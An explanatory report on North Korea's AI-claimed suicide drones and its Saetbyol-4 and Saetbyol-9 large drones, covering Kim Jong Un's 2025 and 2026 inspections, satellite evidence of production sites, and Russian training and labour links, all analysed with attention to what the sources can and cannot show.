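# Kim Jong Un's 2025 inspections of North Korean AI-equipped attack and reconnaissance drones

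## Which drones did Kim Jong Un inspect, and who builds them?

In 2025 the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un inspected small suicide drones that, according to state media, used artificial intelligence (AI). He also inspected two large models that need a runway: the Saetbyol-4, a jet-powered reconnaissance drone, and the Saetbyol-9, a propeller-driven armed drone. At both of the main inspections, in March and September, Kim ranked drones and AI among the top priorities for modernising the armed forces.

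Most of what outsiders know about these aircraft comes from reports and photographs of Kim's visits issued by North Korea's official Korean Central News Agency (KCNA). The Associated Press cautioned in a caption to a KCNA picture in ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026) that independent journalists had no access to the event and that the content cannot be independently verified. Commercial satellite images provide a narrower view, showing runways, factory roofs and occasionally a parked aircraft. No outside party is known to have examined any of the drones Kim saw in 2025.

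A suicide drone, also called a one-way attack drone, carries an explosive and destroys itself by crashing into its target. One that can circle while looking for a target is a loitering munition. A reusable drone may carry cameras, or it may fire missiles or drop bombs and then return to load more. 38 North's *Drones and Operational Shift* (2026) describes how armies now use reconnaissance drones to correct artillery fire in real time, and explosive drones in large numbers, which can overload a defence cheaply. Satellite analysts can follow a large reusable drone at its base because it needs a hangar and a runway, but almost everything known about the small suicide drones comes from KCNA's photographs.

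North Korea's interest in drones goes back to the 1970s, when American ones patrolled its coasts, according to *North Korean Strategic UAV Activity at Panghyon Airbase* (April 2025), by Joseph Bermudez and Jennifer Jun of the Washington think tank CSIS. The country acquired target drones and small unmanned aircraft from China, and reportedly tested its first design of its own in 1997. Around 2011 it bought several MQM-107D Streakers, American target drones, from a Middle Eastern state that appears to have been Syria, according to Martin Williams in 38 North's *Current Status of North Korea's Drone Program* (September 2025). Williams writes that television footage of a March 2013 army drill appears to confirm the purchase. Bermudez and Jun think the attack drone that North Korea paraded and demonstrated in those years was a separate design, with a wingspan of about 5.3 m against 3 m for the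 American model they compare it with. The wrecks of several North Korean drones turned up just south of the border in 2014. They were simple fixed-wing aircraft, some apparently Chinese, that took still photographs along a pre-programmed route. The programme changed scale on 26 July 2023, when Kim showed Russia's then defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, the Saetbyol-4 and the Saetbyol-9 at an arms exhibition in Pyongyang.

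### The two large drones

Both aircraft look like well-known American drones. The wingspans below are 38 North's estimates. The lengths come from CSIS, which marks its dimensions as unconfirmed.

| | Saetbyol-4 | Saetbyol-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Role, in state media's words | "strategic reconnaissance drone" | "multi-purpose combat drone" |
| Engine | turbojet or turbofan | propeller engine |
| Wingspan | about 35 m | about 20 m |
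| Length | about 12 m | about 9 m |
| US aircraft it resembles | RQ-4B Global Hawk, 14.5 m long | MQ-9A Reaper, 11 m long |
| Early satellite sighting at Panghyon | 14 June 2023 | 25 September 2022 |

On these figures, each North Korean drone is a little under a fifth shorter than its American counterpart, so CSIS rejects the word "clone". Its analysts think the designers borrowed proven airframe shapes to save development time, and that the numbers 4 and 9 may be meant to suggest American levels of performance. They also note that the Saetbyol-4 is close in size and shape to a Chinese drone, the WZ-7 Soaring Dragon. Some parts may be older, as 38 North reports that the landing gear and the rear of the engine resemble those of the MiG-21, a Soviet-designed fighter that North Korea has long flown. South Korean analysts quickly cautioned that similar looks did not mean similar performance.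 *Seoul speeds up deployment of anti-drone measures against N. Korea's evolving threats* reports that Yang Uk of the Asan Institute for Policy Studies called the two types merely look-alikes.

The Saetbyol-4 that Kim inspected in March 2025 differed visibly from the 2023 aircraft. It had a new optical window under the nose, changes to parts of the wing, and new panels on both sides of the body, which 38 North thinks may be for electronic intelligence (collecting radio and radar signals). The wingspan may also have grown by 5 m, though that figure rests on one measurement. NK Pro's *North Korea testing larger new recon drone, pushing deployment plan* gives a span of about 40 m, measured on a satellite image of 22 January 2025, and CSIS suspects that the aircraft in an image from the same day is the one Kim saw two months later. The same drone appeared again at Sunchon airfield in May and at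 Panghyon in September.

The Saetbyol-9 has three weapon mounts under each wing and what looks like a large camera unit below the nose. Television clips from 2023 show one firing a missile. 38 North reported in September 2025 that no updated version had appeared, but CSIS's *North Korean UAVs at Panghyon* (March 2026) noted small airframe changes and varying weapon loads on both types over the previous two years.

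### The Kumsong series and the quadcopters

At least six smaller drones debuted at an arms exhibition in November 2024. State media first named them publicly in September 2025, calling them the Kumsong series of tactical attack drones. Williams sorted them by eye from photographs because state television has never shown video of one and KCNA usually blurs them heavily.

The smallest looks like a chunky model aeroplane with a propeller, and test photographs show it with cars and trucks as targets. Two others have wings that form an X when seen from the front. A burst of gas launches the smaller X-wing from a tube, while a small rocket helps launch the larger one from a rail. They are otherwise so alike that Williams wonders whether they are one design built in two sizes to test two launch methods. KCNA has shown an X-wing drone attacking armoured targets, including a tank in March 2025. The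 fourth is a canard, a propeller drone with small forewings ahead of its main wings, and it also takes off from a rail with a rocket boost. The remaining two have the widest wings and hardly feature in state media's coverage of the demonstrations for Kim. Williams suggests that they may be reconnaissance aircraft that the military would rather not publicise, in which case the label "attack drone" does not fit the whole series, or that North Korea may have dropped them.

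Kim has also looked at three quadcopters (small four-rotor helicopters) of different sizes. The largest seems to be more than a metre across. In one KCNA picture, a quadcopter drops a munition on a tank, so it is a reusable attack drone rather than a suicide drone. It is unclear who made the quadcopters, and 38 North thinks they may come from abroad.

Kim has since displayed a wider range of drones. On 29 October 2026 he opened an exhibition at Wonsan-Kalma, which South Korea's Unification Ministry described as the North's first devoted only to drones. Reddy (2026), in *Kim Jong Un calls for ‘absolute superiority’ in drones*, reported that it mixed new aircraft with old. KCNA's list, relayed in Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader attends drone technology exhibition* (2026), ranged from "strategic" multipurpose drones to tactical ones and also included suicide drones. The South Korean defence reporter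 Oh Dong-ryong (2026), in *北 '드론 30종'의 허와 실*, put the total at about 30 types. One was a tailless stealth combat drone that nobody outside North Korea had seen before, according to Aviation Week's *North Korea Unveils Tailless Stealth UCAV At Exhibition*. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Highlights From North Korea's Drone-A-Palooza*, call it a "very aspirational" concept. Army Recognition's *North Korea’s Harop-Like Loitering Munition Demonstration Reveals New Clues* (2026) highlights a loitering munition that resembles Israel's Harop, and its launcher.

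### From factory to airbase

The Unmanned Aeronautical Technology Complex oversees the development and production of North Korean drones. It answers to the Munitions Industry Department, which is in charge of arms production. CSIS interprets the complex as an organisation with an unknown number of research institutes and enterprises under it, although its name suggests a place and 38 North writes of Kim visiting it.

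CSIS also reconstructs the route that a large drone takes:

1. Workers at the 6 January Factory, about 5 km south of Panghyon airbase in the north-west of the country, build the aircraft and then take it apart for transport.
2. The parts go to the 4 April Factory, a repair base at the airfield.
3. From there they move to a drone support area on the airbase, where a team puts the aircraft back together and test-flies it. The team probably includes people from the factory, the air force and the Complex's institutes.

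Small drones are harder to trace. The 6 January Factory made some in the past, but CSIS believes it now builds mainly large ones. The other main production site is an unidentified factory in the Pyongyang–Pyongsong area.

It is also unclear who commands the drones once the military has them. Until 2023, CSIS's analysts believed that the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military's intelligence arm, ran the small drones and the Korean People's Army ran the large ones, but they now think this division is changing. They add that observers have often seen drones of an unknown type alongside 300 mm rocket artillery units, probably to find targets for them. Satellite images can show where a building or an aircraft is but cannot confirm any of this, and CSIS relies on interviews with unnamed sources for the chain of command.

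The two main sources use the factory names differently. CSIS treats the 6 January Factory, the Panghyon Fabrication/Assembly Plant and the Panghyon Aircraft Factory as a single place. 38 North maps two separate sites. The Fabrication/Assembly Plant is partly underground and about 4 km south-east of the airfield, and the Aircraft Factory, which state media call "the machine plant managed by Jon Tong Ryol", is 2 km beyond it. The largest new factory hall is at the Aircraft Factory, so if 38 North is right, the hall is not part of the plant where CSIS places the assembly of the large drones.

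### The building work at Panghyon

Satellite images show a good deal of construction since mid-2024, including seven hangars on the airbase. NK Pro's *Suspected North Korean drone base and factory face construction slowdown* dates the first digging to June 2024 and found that work had largely stalled by early October, which it took as a sign of shortages or a lack of urgency. Work soon resumed, and CSIS saw roof frames in place on 22 January 2025 and all seven hangars complete on 28 March, the same week as Kim's visit.

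38 North measured each hangar at 45 m wide, with a 40 m door. A Saetbyol-4 with a 35 m wingspan would fit through the door, but one with a 40 m wingspan, as NK Pro measured, would have no clearance. An older hangar next door is wider, at 50 m, and the January 2025 image shows the drone parked in front of it.

CSIS infers from the hangars that North Korea is setting up a small experimental and test unit of 8 to 16 large drones. It does not explain how it calculated that range, but assuming one or two aircraft per hangar gives a similar one. Two Saetbyol-9s, with a combined wingspan of 40 m, could stand side by side in a 45 m building, but two Saetbyol-4s could not. The estimate describes how many drones the base could house. Nobody has photographed anywhere near 16 large drones there, and CSIS first saw even one of each type outside together in February 2026.

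The factories have also grown. In July 2024, demolition began at the Aircraft Factory to make way for a hall 225 m long with about 9,300 square metres of floor space. By March 2026, the hall's exterior was finished and a covered walkway joined it to two more buildings in a line 415 m long, according to 38 North's *New Fabrication Buildings at Kusong Facility* (2026). (Kusong is the city that includes Panghyon.) A separate complex with at least three 125 m halls was under construction just south of the Fabrication/Assembly Plant. NK Pro's *New construction underway near North Korean aircraft factories amid drone push* dates the start of new factory construction in the area to January 2025.

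It is not known what the halls will produce. NK Pro suggested in *North Korea likely building 7 large hangars at advanced drone airbase* that the rebuilt factory might make the large drones or the small suicide drones. The location and timing favour drones of some kind, and Kim called for more production capacity in September 2025. But the same factory has made light aircraft and has links to helicopter and missile work. 38 North calls the purpose of the 125 m halls unclear.

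Some of the latest work at Panghyon is for drone demonstrations. SI Analytics' *DPRK Air Force Modernization* (2026) reported a new target area there in April 2026 and large viewing stands from May. By August, the site also had launch pads for small suicide drones, according to SI Analytics' *Additional Small Kamikaze Drone Launch Pads Installed for Large-Scale Demonstration* (2026).

### How many Saetbyol-9s are there?

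North Korea publishes no production figures, so 38 North counted aircraft in state media's pictures, with the help of the serial numbers painted on them. For the Saetbyol-9 the count runs as follows:

- One stood at the July 2023 exhibition, with a serial number ending in 009.
- Four rolled through Pyongyang in the parade a day later. Two of their numbers were legible, 2101005 and 2101007.
- One flew over the city before the parade began. Its number was not legible.

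That makes 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. An aircraft numbered 2101003 appeared at the November 2024 exhibition and flew past Kim in May 2025, but it doesn't raise the total because it could be one of the three whose numbers were unreadable in 2023. 38 North gives the exhibition aircraft's full number as 2102009. This is probably a typo for 2101009, since the prefix 2102 otherwise belongs to the Saetbyol-4, and it doesn't affect the total.

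The count assumes that no aircraft appeared twice during those two days, which 38 North thinks is likely. If the exhibition drone and the one in the air were also the two parade drones whose numbers were illegible, the total would fall to four. If the assumption holds, North Korea has built at least six airframes, and it may have others that it never showed on camera. The number 009 suggests that nine were built, provided the series starts at 001 and has no gaps. Gaps are quite possible, since all four legible numbers are odd.

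The same method gives at least two Saetbyol-4 airframes, numbered 2102001 and 2102002. The version Kim saw in March 2025 had an eight-digit number, 21070601, and could be a third airframe or a rebuilt older one.

None of this shows how many drones are in service. An aircraft paraded in 2023 may since have crashed or been stripped for parts, and one built for tests may never have joined a unit. Asia Business Daily nonetheless reported 38 North's figures as the number of drones that North Korea "currently possesses", and reported the six types of Kumsong drone as six aircraft.

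## What happened at the 2025 inspections, and what did Kim say about AI?

On 25 and 26 March 2025, Kim watched tests of suicide drones that, according to KCNA, used new AI technology. On 18 September, he watched a test of the Kumsong drones and told officials to develop AI quickly and expand drone production. In the passages that foreign news agencies quoted, KCNA described only the March suicide drones as using AI, not the large reconnaissance drone or the Kumsong drones.

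Most readers outside North Korea met KCNA's words through those agencies' summaries, which differ in small ways that sometimes change the meaning. The two tests also belong to a longer series of events, of which these are the main ones:

| Date | Occasion | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2024 | Test during a visit to a drone institute | Small suicide drones |
| Reported 15 November 2024 | Test of drones from the Unmanned Aeronautical Technology Complex | Small suicide drones |
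| November 2024 | Arms exhibition | At least six small types; Saetbyol-9 |
| 25–26 March 2025 | Test at an undisclosed place | Suicide drones; Saetbyol-4 |
| May 2025 | Display at Sunchon airfield | Saetbyol-4; Saetbyol-9 |
| 18 September 2025 | Test, probably at Panghyon | Kumsong series; Saetbyol-4 |
| Late November 2025 | Air force anniversary at Kalma airfield, Wonsan | Two Saetbyol-9s; one Saetbyol-4 |
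| 29 October 2026 | Drone exhibition at Wonsan-Kalma | About 30 types, including the Saetbyol-9 |

### The orders of 2024

Kim called for drones with AI seven months before state media claimed that any had it. NK News' *Kim Jong Un inspects new ‘suicide drones,’ urges incorporation of AI* (2024) reported that he inspected small suicide drones and urged the military to incorporate AI in their development. He was visiting the drone institute of the country's defence science academy. According to a Korean-language Benzinga account that draws on Reuters, the drones flew various preset routes, then correctly identified and destroyed their targets, including a mock tank.

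State media was already describing drones that "identified" targets while Kim was still asking for AI. The word may mean only that the drones hit the right object, since a drone that follows a preset route to a known position does not have to recognise anything.

Kim also called for more suicide drones for infantry and special operations units. He asked for underwater suicide drones, strategic reconnaissance drones and multipurpose attack drones as well.

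Three months later, Kim called for a serial production system "as early as possible", followed by "full-scale mass production", according to DW's *North Korea orders mass production of suicide drones* (2024). KCNA said that the drones had different ranges, were meant for targets on land and at sea, and had hit their test targets "precisely". Kim's reasons were that such drones cost little to make and have many uses. He added that their spread around the world made it urgent to update military theory. DW's account does not mention AI.

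### March 2025: new AI in the suicide drones

KCNA's report of 27 March 2025 covered Kim's two-day visit to the Unmanned Aeronautical Technology Complex and a research group for electronic warfare. The report did not name a place, and a photo caption in China Daily's *DPRK top leader guides work on unmanned tech, electronic warfare* (2025), a story by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, gives the location as undisclosed. Janes, the defence publisher, identified the large aircraft beside Kim as the Saetbyol-4. Kim also toured an airborne early-warning aircraft, which many outlets treated as the bigger news.

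According to Xinhua's summary, KCNA described the reconnaissance and suicide drones as "newly developed and being produced". So four months after the mass-production order, North Korea was claiming that production had begun. KCNA said the test proved the reconnaissance drone's "innovative performance" and showed that the suicide drones could carry out various tactical attack missions. Xinhua gave no range, payload or hit rate for either type.

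The Associated Press, in CTV News' *Kim observes tests of North Korea's new reconnaissance and attack drones*, reported that KCNA said the reconnaissance drone could track multiple targets and monitor troop movements on land and at sea. Photographs showed exploding drones crashing into military vehicles. A Reuters report carried by Taiwan News described a fixed-wing drone closing in on a tank-shaped target, which then burst into flames.

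NK News quoted state media as describing "suicide attack drones incorporating new artificial intelligence (AI) technology", and listed the reconnaissance drone separately. The Korea Times (2025), in a story by the South Korean agency Yonhap, also separated the two, referring to "drones with AI technology and a reconnaissance drone". The AP likewise attributed the AI, which it called unspecified, to the exploding drones. All three newsrooms worked from the same KCNA report, so their agreement is good evidence that KCNA made this distinction too.

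Shorter wording can obscure this distinction. *Kim Jong Un oversees tests of AI suicide drones* (Sobhan, 2025), which DW compiled from agency copy, refers to "AI-enabled suicide drones and reconnaissance drones", and a reader could take "AI-enabled" to describe both. KCNA's claim about tracking several targets may encourage the same reading, since software often does the tracking. But an operator watching a camera picture can also follow targets, and none of these accounts quotes KCNA as attributing the tracking to AI.

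Sources also differ on what Kim was describing in another remark. Janes reported him saying that the early-warning aircraft would play a major role in monitoring potential threats and collecting vital intelligence. Xinhua reported that he said this about the "special means" that the electronic warfare group had developed. The Korea Daily's *North Korea unveils AI-powered suicide drones during Kim Jong-un’s inspection* also links the remark to the group's equipment.

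At the March inspection, Kim said that unmanned equipment and AI "should be top-prioritized and developed" in modernising the armed forces. Janes, working from North Korean state television, translated the line as "should be given the highest priority". Kim treated drones and AI as one field and did not rank one above the other.

He also called for a long-term state plan to speed up work on what KCNA called "intelligent drones". He argued that countries were competing to make such drones a major military instrument and were finding ever more uses for them. The Korea Daily describes the plan as a national roadmap. Xinhua reported no deadline, budget or number of aircraft for it, and the phrase "intelligent drones" does not specify how much a drone would have to do by itself to qualify. According to the AP, Kim also approved plans to expand production.

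### May 2025: the Saetbyol-9 at an air display

In May, the Saetbyol-4 from the March inspection appeared at Sunchon airfield, and a Saetbyol-9, North Korea's best-known armed drone, flew past Kim. This was the Saetbyol-9's first appearance in the 2025 events listed above. The March reports describe one large reconnaissance drone and suicide drones but no Saetbyol-9, so KCNA's AI claim that month did not cover it.

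### September 2025: the Kumsong series and "newly-introduced" AI

The test on 18 September was much like the one in March. China Daily's *Top DPRK leader inspects unmanned aeronautical technology complex* (2025), another Xinhua story, cites KCNA as reporting that officials briefed Kim on strategic and tactical surveillance drones and "multipurpose drones". KCNA said the test proved the "military strategic value" of the surveillance drone and the "excellent combat effectiveness" of the Kumsong-series tactical attack drones. Pictures showed a drone taking off and then destroying a target. The Korea Daily's *North Korea tests new suicide drone weapons, some possibly AI-powered* reported that the targets were mock-ups of American military vehicles.

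UNITED24 Media's *North Korea tests Kumson tactical drones under Kim Jong Un's command* called this the first test of the Kumson series. The name was new, but state media had already shown these drones, one of them in the March test.

The phrase "multipurpose drones" may mean that the Saetbyol-9 was also part of the September event, because state media use nearly the same label for that aircraft. Officials may have briefed Kim on it, but the results KCNA claimed concerned only the surveillance drone and the Kumsong series.

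CP24 quoted KCNA's English text, in which Kim ordered "efforts to rapidly developing [sic] the newly-introduced artificial intelligence technology". "Newly-introduced" implies that AI had already entered the programme somewhere, which fits the claim of six months earlier, but the phrase does not identify the aircraft. The order to develop the technology rapidly suggests that Kim did not regard the work as finished. When KCNA praised the Kumsong drones, it cited their combat effectiveness.

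Readers can still infer from KCNA's March and September reports that Kumsong drones have AI. KCNA said in March that suicide drones had new AI, and at least one type from that test belongs to the Kumsong family, which it named in September. The inference is reasonable but loose, since KCNA did not specify in March which of the several types had the AI. The Korea Daily's headline called the drones "possibly AI-powered". CP24 was more cautious and described the order as one for research into the possible use of AI.

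News outlets also disagreed about what Kim had ranked first. In CP24's quotation, the "top-priority and important task" was drones. Al Jazeera's *Kim Jong Un declares AI military drone development a ‘top priority’* reported that it was the use of AI, and UNITED24 Media reported that it was AI and drone capabilities together. The difference matters little because Kim had already mentioned both in one sentence in March.

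Kim also told officials to expand and strengthen drone production capacity. He signed a document that Xinhua described as a plan for an "organizational and structural measure" to increase the technological potential of the Unmanned Aeronautical Technology Complex. TRT World's *Kim oversees North Korea attack drone test, pushes AI advancement* (2025) described this as a restructuring of the complex to support research and development. If so, the document may be unrelated to the long-term national plan that Kim had requested in March. Neither outlet reported the document's contents.

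Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification in Seoul told CP24 that Kim sees drone technology as critical to "great power status". Hong listed "autonomous mission execution" among the reasons for concern. This was his own assessment of what such drones could offer, and it went beyond what KCNA had claimed for the Kumsong series.

The site of the September test is uncertain. TRT World placed it at the complex, which may be an organisation and not a single location. The Korea Daily placed it at research and production facilities belonging to the complex, while captions in China Daily and Al Jazeera describe the location as undisclosed. Xinhua's story has a Pyongyang dateline, but a dateline normally shows where a correspondent filed, so it is weak evidence of where the drones flew. The Saetbyol-4 was at Panghyon airbase that month, so at least the part of the event involving that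 large drone most likely took place there. The small drones need no runway and could have attacked targets elsewhere.

### November 2025: armed drones at the air force's anniversary

Kim saw both large drones again in late November, at a ceremony for the air force's 80th anniversary. He promised the service "new strategic military assets", according to Majumdar in *North Korea's air force displays new capabilities*, a Janes report on KCNA's pictures. The display also included mobile missile launchers, the early-warning aircraft and fighters with what seemed to be new missiles.

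Two of the drones were Saetbyol-9s, each armed with eight missiles resembling the American Hellfire and two glide bombs that Janes puts at 50–100 kg. They were different versions of the type. One had broader wings, which Majumdar took as a sign of lower speed, and an antenna only on its underside, while the other had antennas above and below. Majumdar judged the broad-winged version to be less advanced.

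The single Saetbyol-4 had the serial number 21070602, one higher than that of the aircraft Kim inspected in March. This suggests a second airframe of the updated version, unless someone had repainted the first. Majumdar reports no test and no claim about AI. The ceremony matters more as a sign that the air force would have the drones. It presented them as part of its own strength, whereas at the March and September tests they had been shown as the work of their developers.

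### October 2026: "absolute superiority"

On 29 October 2026, Kim opened a drone exhibition titled "Unmanned Aeronautical Technology Development-2026". KCNA did not name the site. Hong Yeon-ju (2026), in *김정은, 김주애와 600㎜ 방사포 사격 관람... “힘이 곧 평화”*, reported that the structures in the pictures pointed to Kalma airfield, where the air force had marked its anniversary. The AP's caption placed the event in the Wonsan-Kalma coastal tourist area. Kim's wife and daughter attended, along with officials from the munitions industry and the defence ministry.

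In his speech Kim said that aiming for "absolute superiority" in drones was an "indispensable option", given how modern warfare was changing. He also announced steps to expand drone technology rapidly, but KCNA did not specify them, according to an AP story carried by ABC News. Reuters, in AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026), reported that he made the use of high-level AI in unmanned weapons a top priority. Sputnik's *朝中社：金正恩呼吁加速发展人工智能无人武器装备* (2026), a Chinese-language story by the Russian state agency, reported that he ordered officials to speed up work on core technologies for unmanned weapons, integrate AI into them, and raise their combat capability.

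Kim had made the same request in August 2024. State media had claimed a first success in March 2025, but nineteen months later he was still telling his engineers to put AI into unmanned weapons. Perhaps he wanted better AI, or AI in more kinds of drone, as the term "high-level" suggests. The repeated request makes it unlikely that AI had become standard equipment across the fleet.

In the Korean text that Hong quotes, Kim said that just as the country had secured its position as a nuclear power and was making leaps in conventional forces, its scientists must produce miraculous results in unmanned aviation and "defence AI". He cited the nuclear programme as an example of past success and did not call for AI in nuclear weapons in that sentence. VnExpress' *Cuộc triển lãm phô diễn năng lực UAV của Triều Tiên* (2026) reports that he demanded breakthroughs in AI to serve the nuclear programme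 and upgrade conventional weapons, but it seems to have merged the two halves of his comparison.

A live-fire demonstration followed. KCNA said that suicide drones, cruise missiles and air-to-surface missiles from multipurpose drones had struck an island target with 100 per cent accuracy, and that the event had satisfactorily verified the combat reliability of all the important weapons. The claim as Hong quotes it does not include the number of shots, so the percentage means very little. South Korea's military detected part of the event, reporting around ten projectiles, including short-range ballistic missiles. This supports KCNA's account of a rocket firing that day but does not confirm the drones' accuracy.

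The Saetbyol-9 had a larger role here than in 2025. Lee Jong-yoon (2026), in *北 김정은 "힘이 곧 평화" 드론 공습 참관*, reported that North Korea showed it launching an air-to-surface cruise missile for the first time. VnExpress made the broader claim that these were the first published images of the type launching any guided missile, which is doubtful because state television had shown one firing a missile in 2023.

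Photographs from the exhibition showed racks of small suicide drones. Lee reported that North Korea revealed a plant assembling quadcopter suicide drones of a standard design, which he took as proof that it could mass-produce them. Such a plant would be expected two years after Kim ordered serial production, but a photograph of one does not show its monthly output, and the remarks KCNA quoted give no figure.

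## How much came from Russia and the war in Ukraine?

Russia has trained North Korean soldiers to use drones, and North Koreans now work in at least one Russian drone factory. No public evidence shows that Russia supplied the designs of the drones Kim inspected in 2025, or the AI that KCNA attributed to some of them. A spokesman for South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS) was talking about a different aircraft when he made a widely repeated remark that seems to link Russia to the AI drones.

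### What the troops learned

North Korea sent more than 11,000 soldiers to Russia in late 2024, and by December some were fighting in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian forces had entered that August. Russian forces taught them artillery, drone operations and infantry skills such as trench clearing, according to *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). The report attributes the information about training to one unnamed member state. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, formed the MSMT in 2024 after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea.

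According to CSIS's summary, South Korea's main civilian intelligence agency, the National Intelligence Service (NIS), had already reported in March 2025 that North Korean troops in Russia were learning modern drone tactics, including how to operate strike and reconnaissance drones. The summary does not give the number of trainees or the drone models they flew.

In January the NIS told lawmakers that the troops were suffering heavy casualties, probably because they were struggling to adapt to drones and other elements of modern warfare. ABC News' *North Korea sent 3,000 more troops to Russia, according to South's assessment*, an Associated Press story, reports the JCS's estimate that around 4,000 of some 11,000 soldiers had been killed or injured. Ukrainian officials nonetheless thought the survivors were gaining crucial experience. ISDP (2026), a brief from a Stockholm institute, argues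 that fighting among first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera, is changing North Korean doctrine.

By August 2026, Ukraine was describing North Koreans as drone operators themselves. *North Korea boosts support for Russia to include drone operators, Ukraine says* (Paton Walsh, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports that a senior Ukrainian intelligence official told CNN that a new wave of troops, already 8,500 strong in Russia, included a drone unit that could attack targets inside Ukraine. *КНДР перебросила в РФ тысячи военных* (Poznyakovskaya, 2026) gives Ukrainian military intelligence's figure of about 400 operators, or roughly one soldier in 21. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and its claim concerns what the unit could do, not an attack it had carried out.

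The training claim is the best supported of the three. South Korea, Ukraine and an MSMT member all make it, and Russia and North Korea acknowledged the deployment in April 2025. But soldiers mostly bring home flying skills and tactics. They may also tell designers what a useful drone needs, although Kim had already asked for more suicide drones for infantry and special operations units before any of the troops left.

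### North Korean workers at Alabuga

Claims that Russia is helping North Korea produce drones centre on the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, a long-range one-way attack drone. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukrainian military intelligence, claimed in June 2025 that Russia was helping North Korea's efforts to build it. He warned in TWZ's *North Korea Sending Russia Thousand Of Workers To Build Shahed Drones* that the drones would help Kim overwhelm air defences and strike anywhere in South Korea. A year later, North Korea had not yet demonstrated a long-range strike drone, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update* (2026).

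There is better evidence that North Koreans help to build Gerans in Russia. The main plant is in the Alabuga special economic zone, at Yelabuga in Tatarstan. In late 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia planned to bring in about 12,000 North Korean workers by the end of the year. Its statement, carried in Odessa Journal's *Defence Intelligence*, described a meeting at the Russian foreign ministry in late October between local officials and a North Korean recruiter, Jihyang Technology Trade Company. Long War Journal's *North Korean workers to make Russian drones, Ukrainian intel says* (2025) describes the recruiter's name as one of many used by front companies. According to 38 North's *Alabuga* (2025), it was still unclear that December when the workers would arrive or what they would do. 38 North thought North Korea would probably send not only labourers but also technicians and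 researchers, who would study Russia's improvements to the Shahed.

In September 2026, the MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) stated as fact that North Koreans were making military drones at Alabuga. It expresses "high confidence" in its findings, which draw on information from member governments and open sources. Two months later, *Petty theft case exposes North Korean worker at key Russian drone facility* (Sokolin, 2026) reported that the Yelabuga City Court had convicted a North Korean, Kang Chol Hun, of stealing a credit card and making purchases with it. The case revealed that he worked at a key drone plant. This confirms only one worker, but a Russian court had no obvious reason to support Ukraine's allegations.

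The total number of North Koreans in Russia's drone industry is much less certain. The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026) attributes an estimate of up to 25,000 to the MSMT. Yet the MSMT counts only 15,000 to 30,000 North Korean workers in all of Russia at the end of 2025, and many of those work in other industries. According to the report TWZ relayed in 2025, North Korea was going to send 25,000 people to Alabuga, so the estimate may reflect a plan rather than the number already there.

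The Ukrainian figure of 12,000 workers has a similar problem. In 2025 it referred to workers Russia planned to bring in, but by October 2026, Yonhap's *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (2026) cited an estimate that up to 12,000 "had been assigned" to the complex. Ukraine's chief of the general staff, Andriy Hnatov, has suggested a figure of up to 20,000 for weapons production more broadly. He added that the figures still needed confirmation, according to The Defense Post's *Russia Possibly Recruited N. Korean Workers to Build Attack Drones*.

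Other records show that Russia could be taking in large numbers of North Korean workers. ISW reported that Russia issued more than 36,000 visas to North Koreans in 2025, almost four times as many as in 2024, and that about 98 per cent were student visas. The MSMT says Russia uses such visas to disguise workers as students. At Yelabuga, CSIS counted 67 finished housing units on satellite images, with room for about 20,000 people. The images cannot show who lives there, and the plant also recruits from Africa and Latin America.

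### What the workers could take home

In *Human Rights Abuses in Drone Production at Yelabuga*, the study Yonhap was reporting on, Cha and Kim (2026) predict that North Korean technicians will return with "invaluable lessons" from a mass-production line and from watching Russia refine the Geran. The benefit would depend on the job, since someone who fits the same part all day learns less than an engineer who helps run the line. But the plant would be a useful model for a country that wants to build drones in large numbers. Long War Journal put Russia's output of Shahed-type drones at around 2,700 a month in mid-2025, and by April 2026 ISW was citing an estimate of roughly 5,000 Gerans a month at Alabuga.

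By Ukraine's account, recruitment for the factory began too late to explain the drones Kim saw in 2025. The officials were still discussing the supply of labour more than a month after his September inspection. The Geran is also a long-range weapon, whereas the Kumsong drones are small tactical ones.

Iran's earlier deal with Russia shows what a full transfer of drone production involves. According to Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant*, Iran first shipped disassembled drones for workers at Alabuga to put together. After training, the plant was to make the airframes while still relying on Iranian components and technical help, and later to produce as much as possible locally. None of the sources here reports Russia sending drone kits to North Korea.

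The MSMT's 2025 list of what Russia had given North Korea does not include drones or drone parts either. It does include short-range air defence systems, at least one Pantsir air defence vehicle, and jamming equipment along with the knowledge to operate it. Their absence is some evidence that Russia had not supplied drones or drone parts, because the MSMT's members had every reason to publicise such a transfer. But the list stops at 30 April 2025, and governments may withhold what they know.

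The jamming equipment may be relevant to the new electronic jamming and attack systems Kim saw on his March visit. AFP's *North Korea's Kim oversees test of new 'suicide drones'* (2025) cites a KCNA report that these systems had begun production. Russian help is better documented for electronic warfare than for drones, although the MSMT does not connect its finding to these systems.

There is physical evidence that weapons have also moved from North Korea to Russia. *Russia Is Arming Drones With North Korean Cluster Weapons, Report Says* (The New York Times, 2025) describes how investigators in Ukraine examined a North Korean cluster munition on a Russian drone found near Kherson in September 2025.

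### Did Russia supply the AI?

No government or investigator cited here has produced evidence that Russia gave North Korea AI or guidance technology for its drones. The closest finding is one MSMT member's statement that data Russia sent back on North Korean ballistic missiles improved their guidance. Such data can help engineers correct a missile's errors, but it would not enable a drone to recognise a tank in a camera image.

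Some analysts infer Russian help from the drones' features. In The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*, the South Korean analyst Hong Min calls larger warheads, better optical guidance and fully autonomous strike capabilities "signs of technological collaboration with Russia". The article dates these improvements from March 2023, before North Korea began supplying Russia with arms that September, though the year may be an error. Lim Eul-chul of Kyungnam University instead sees the Kumsong drones as a shift "from imitation to independent sophistication". Both analysts were interpreting what North Korea chose to show, and neither cited a Russian component or program.

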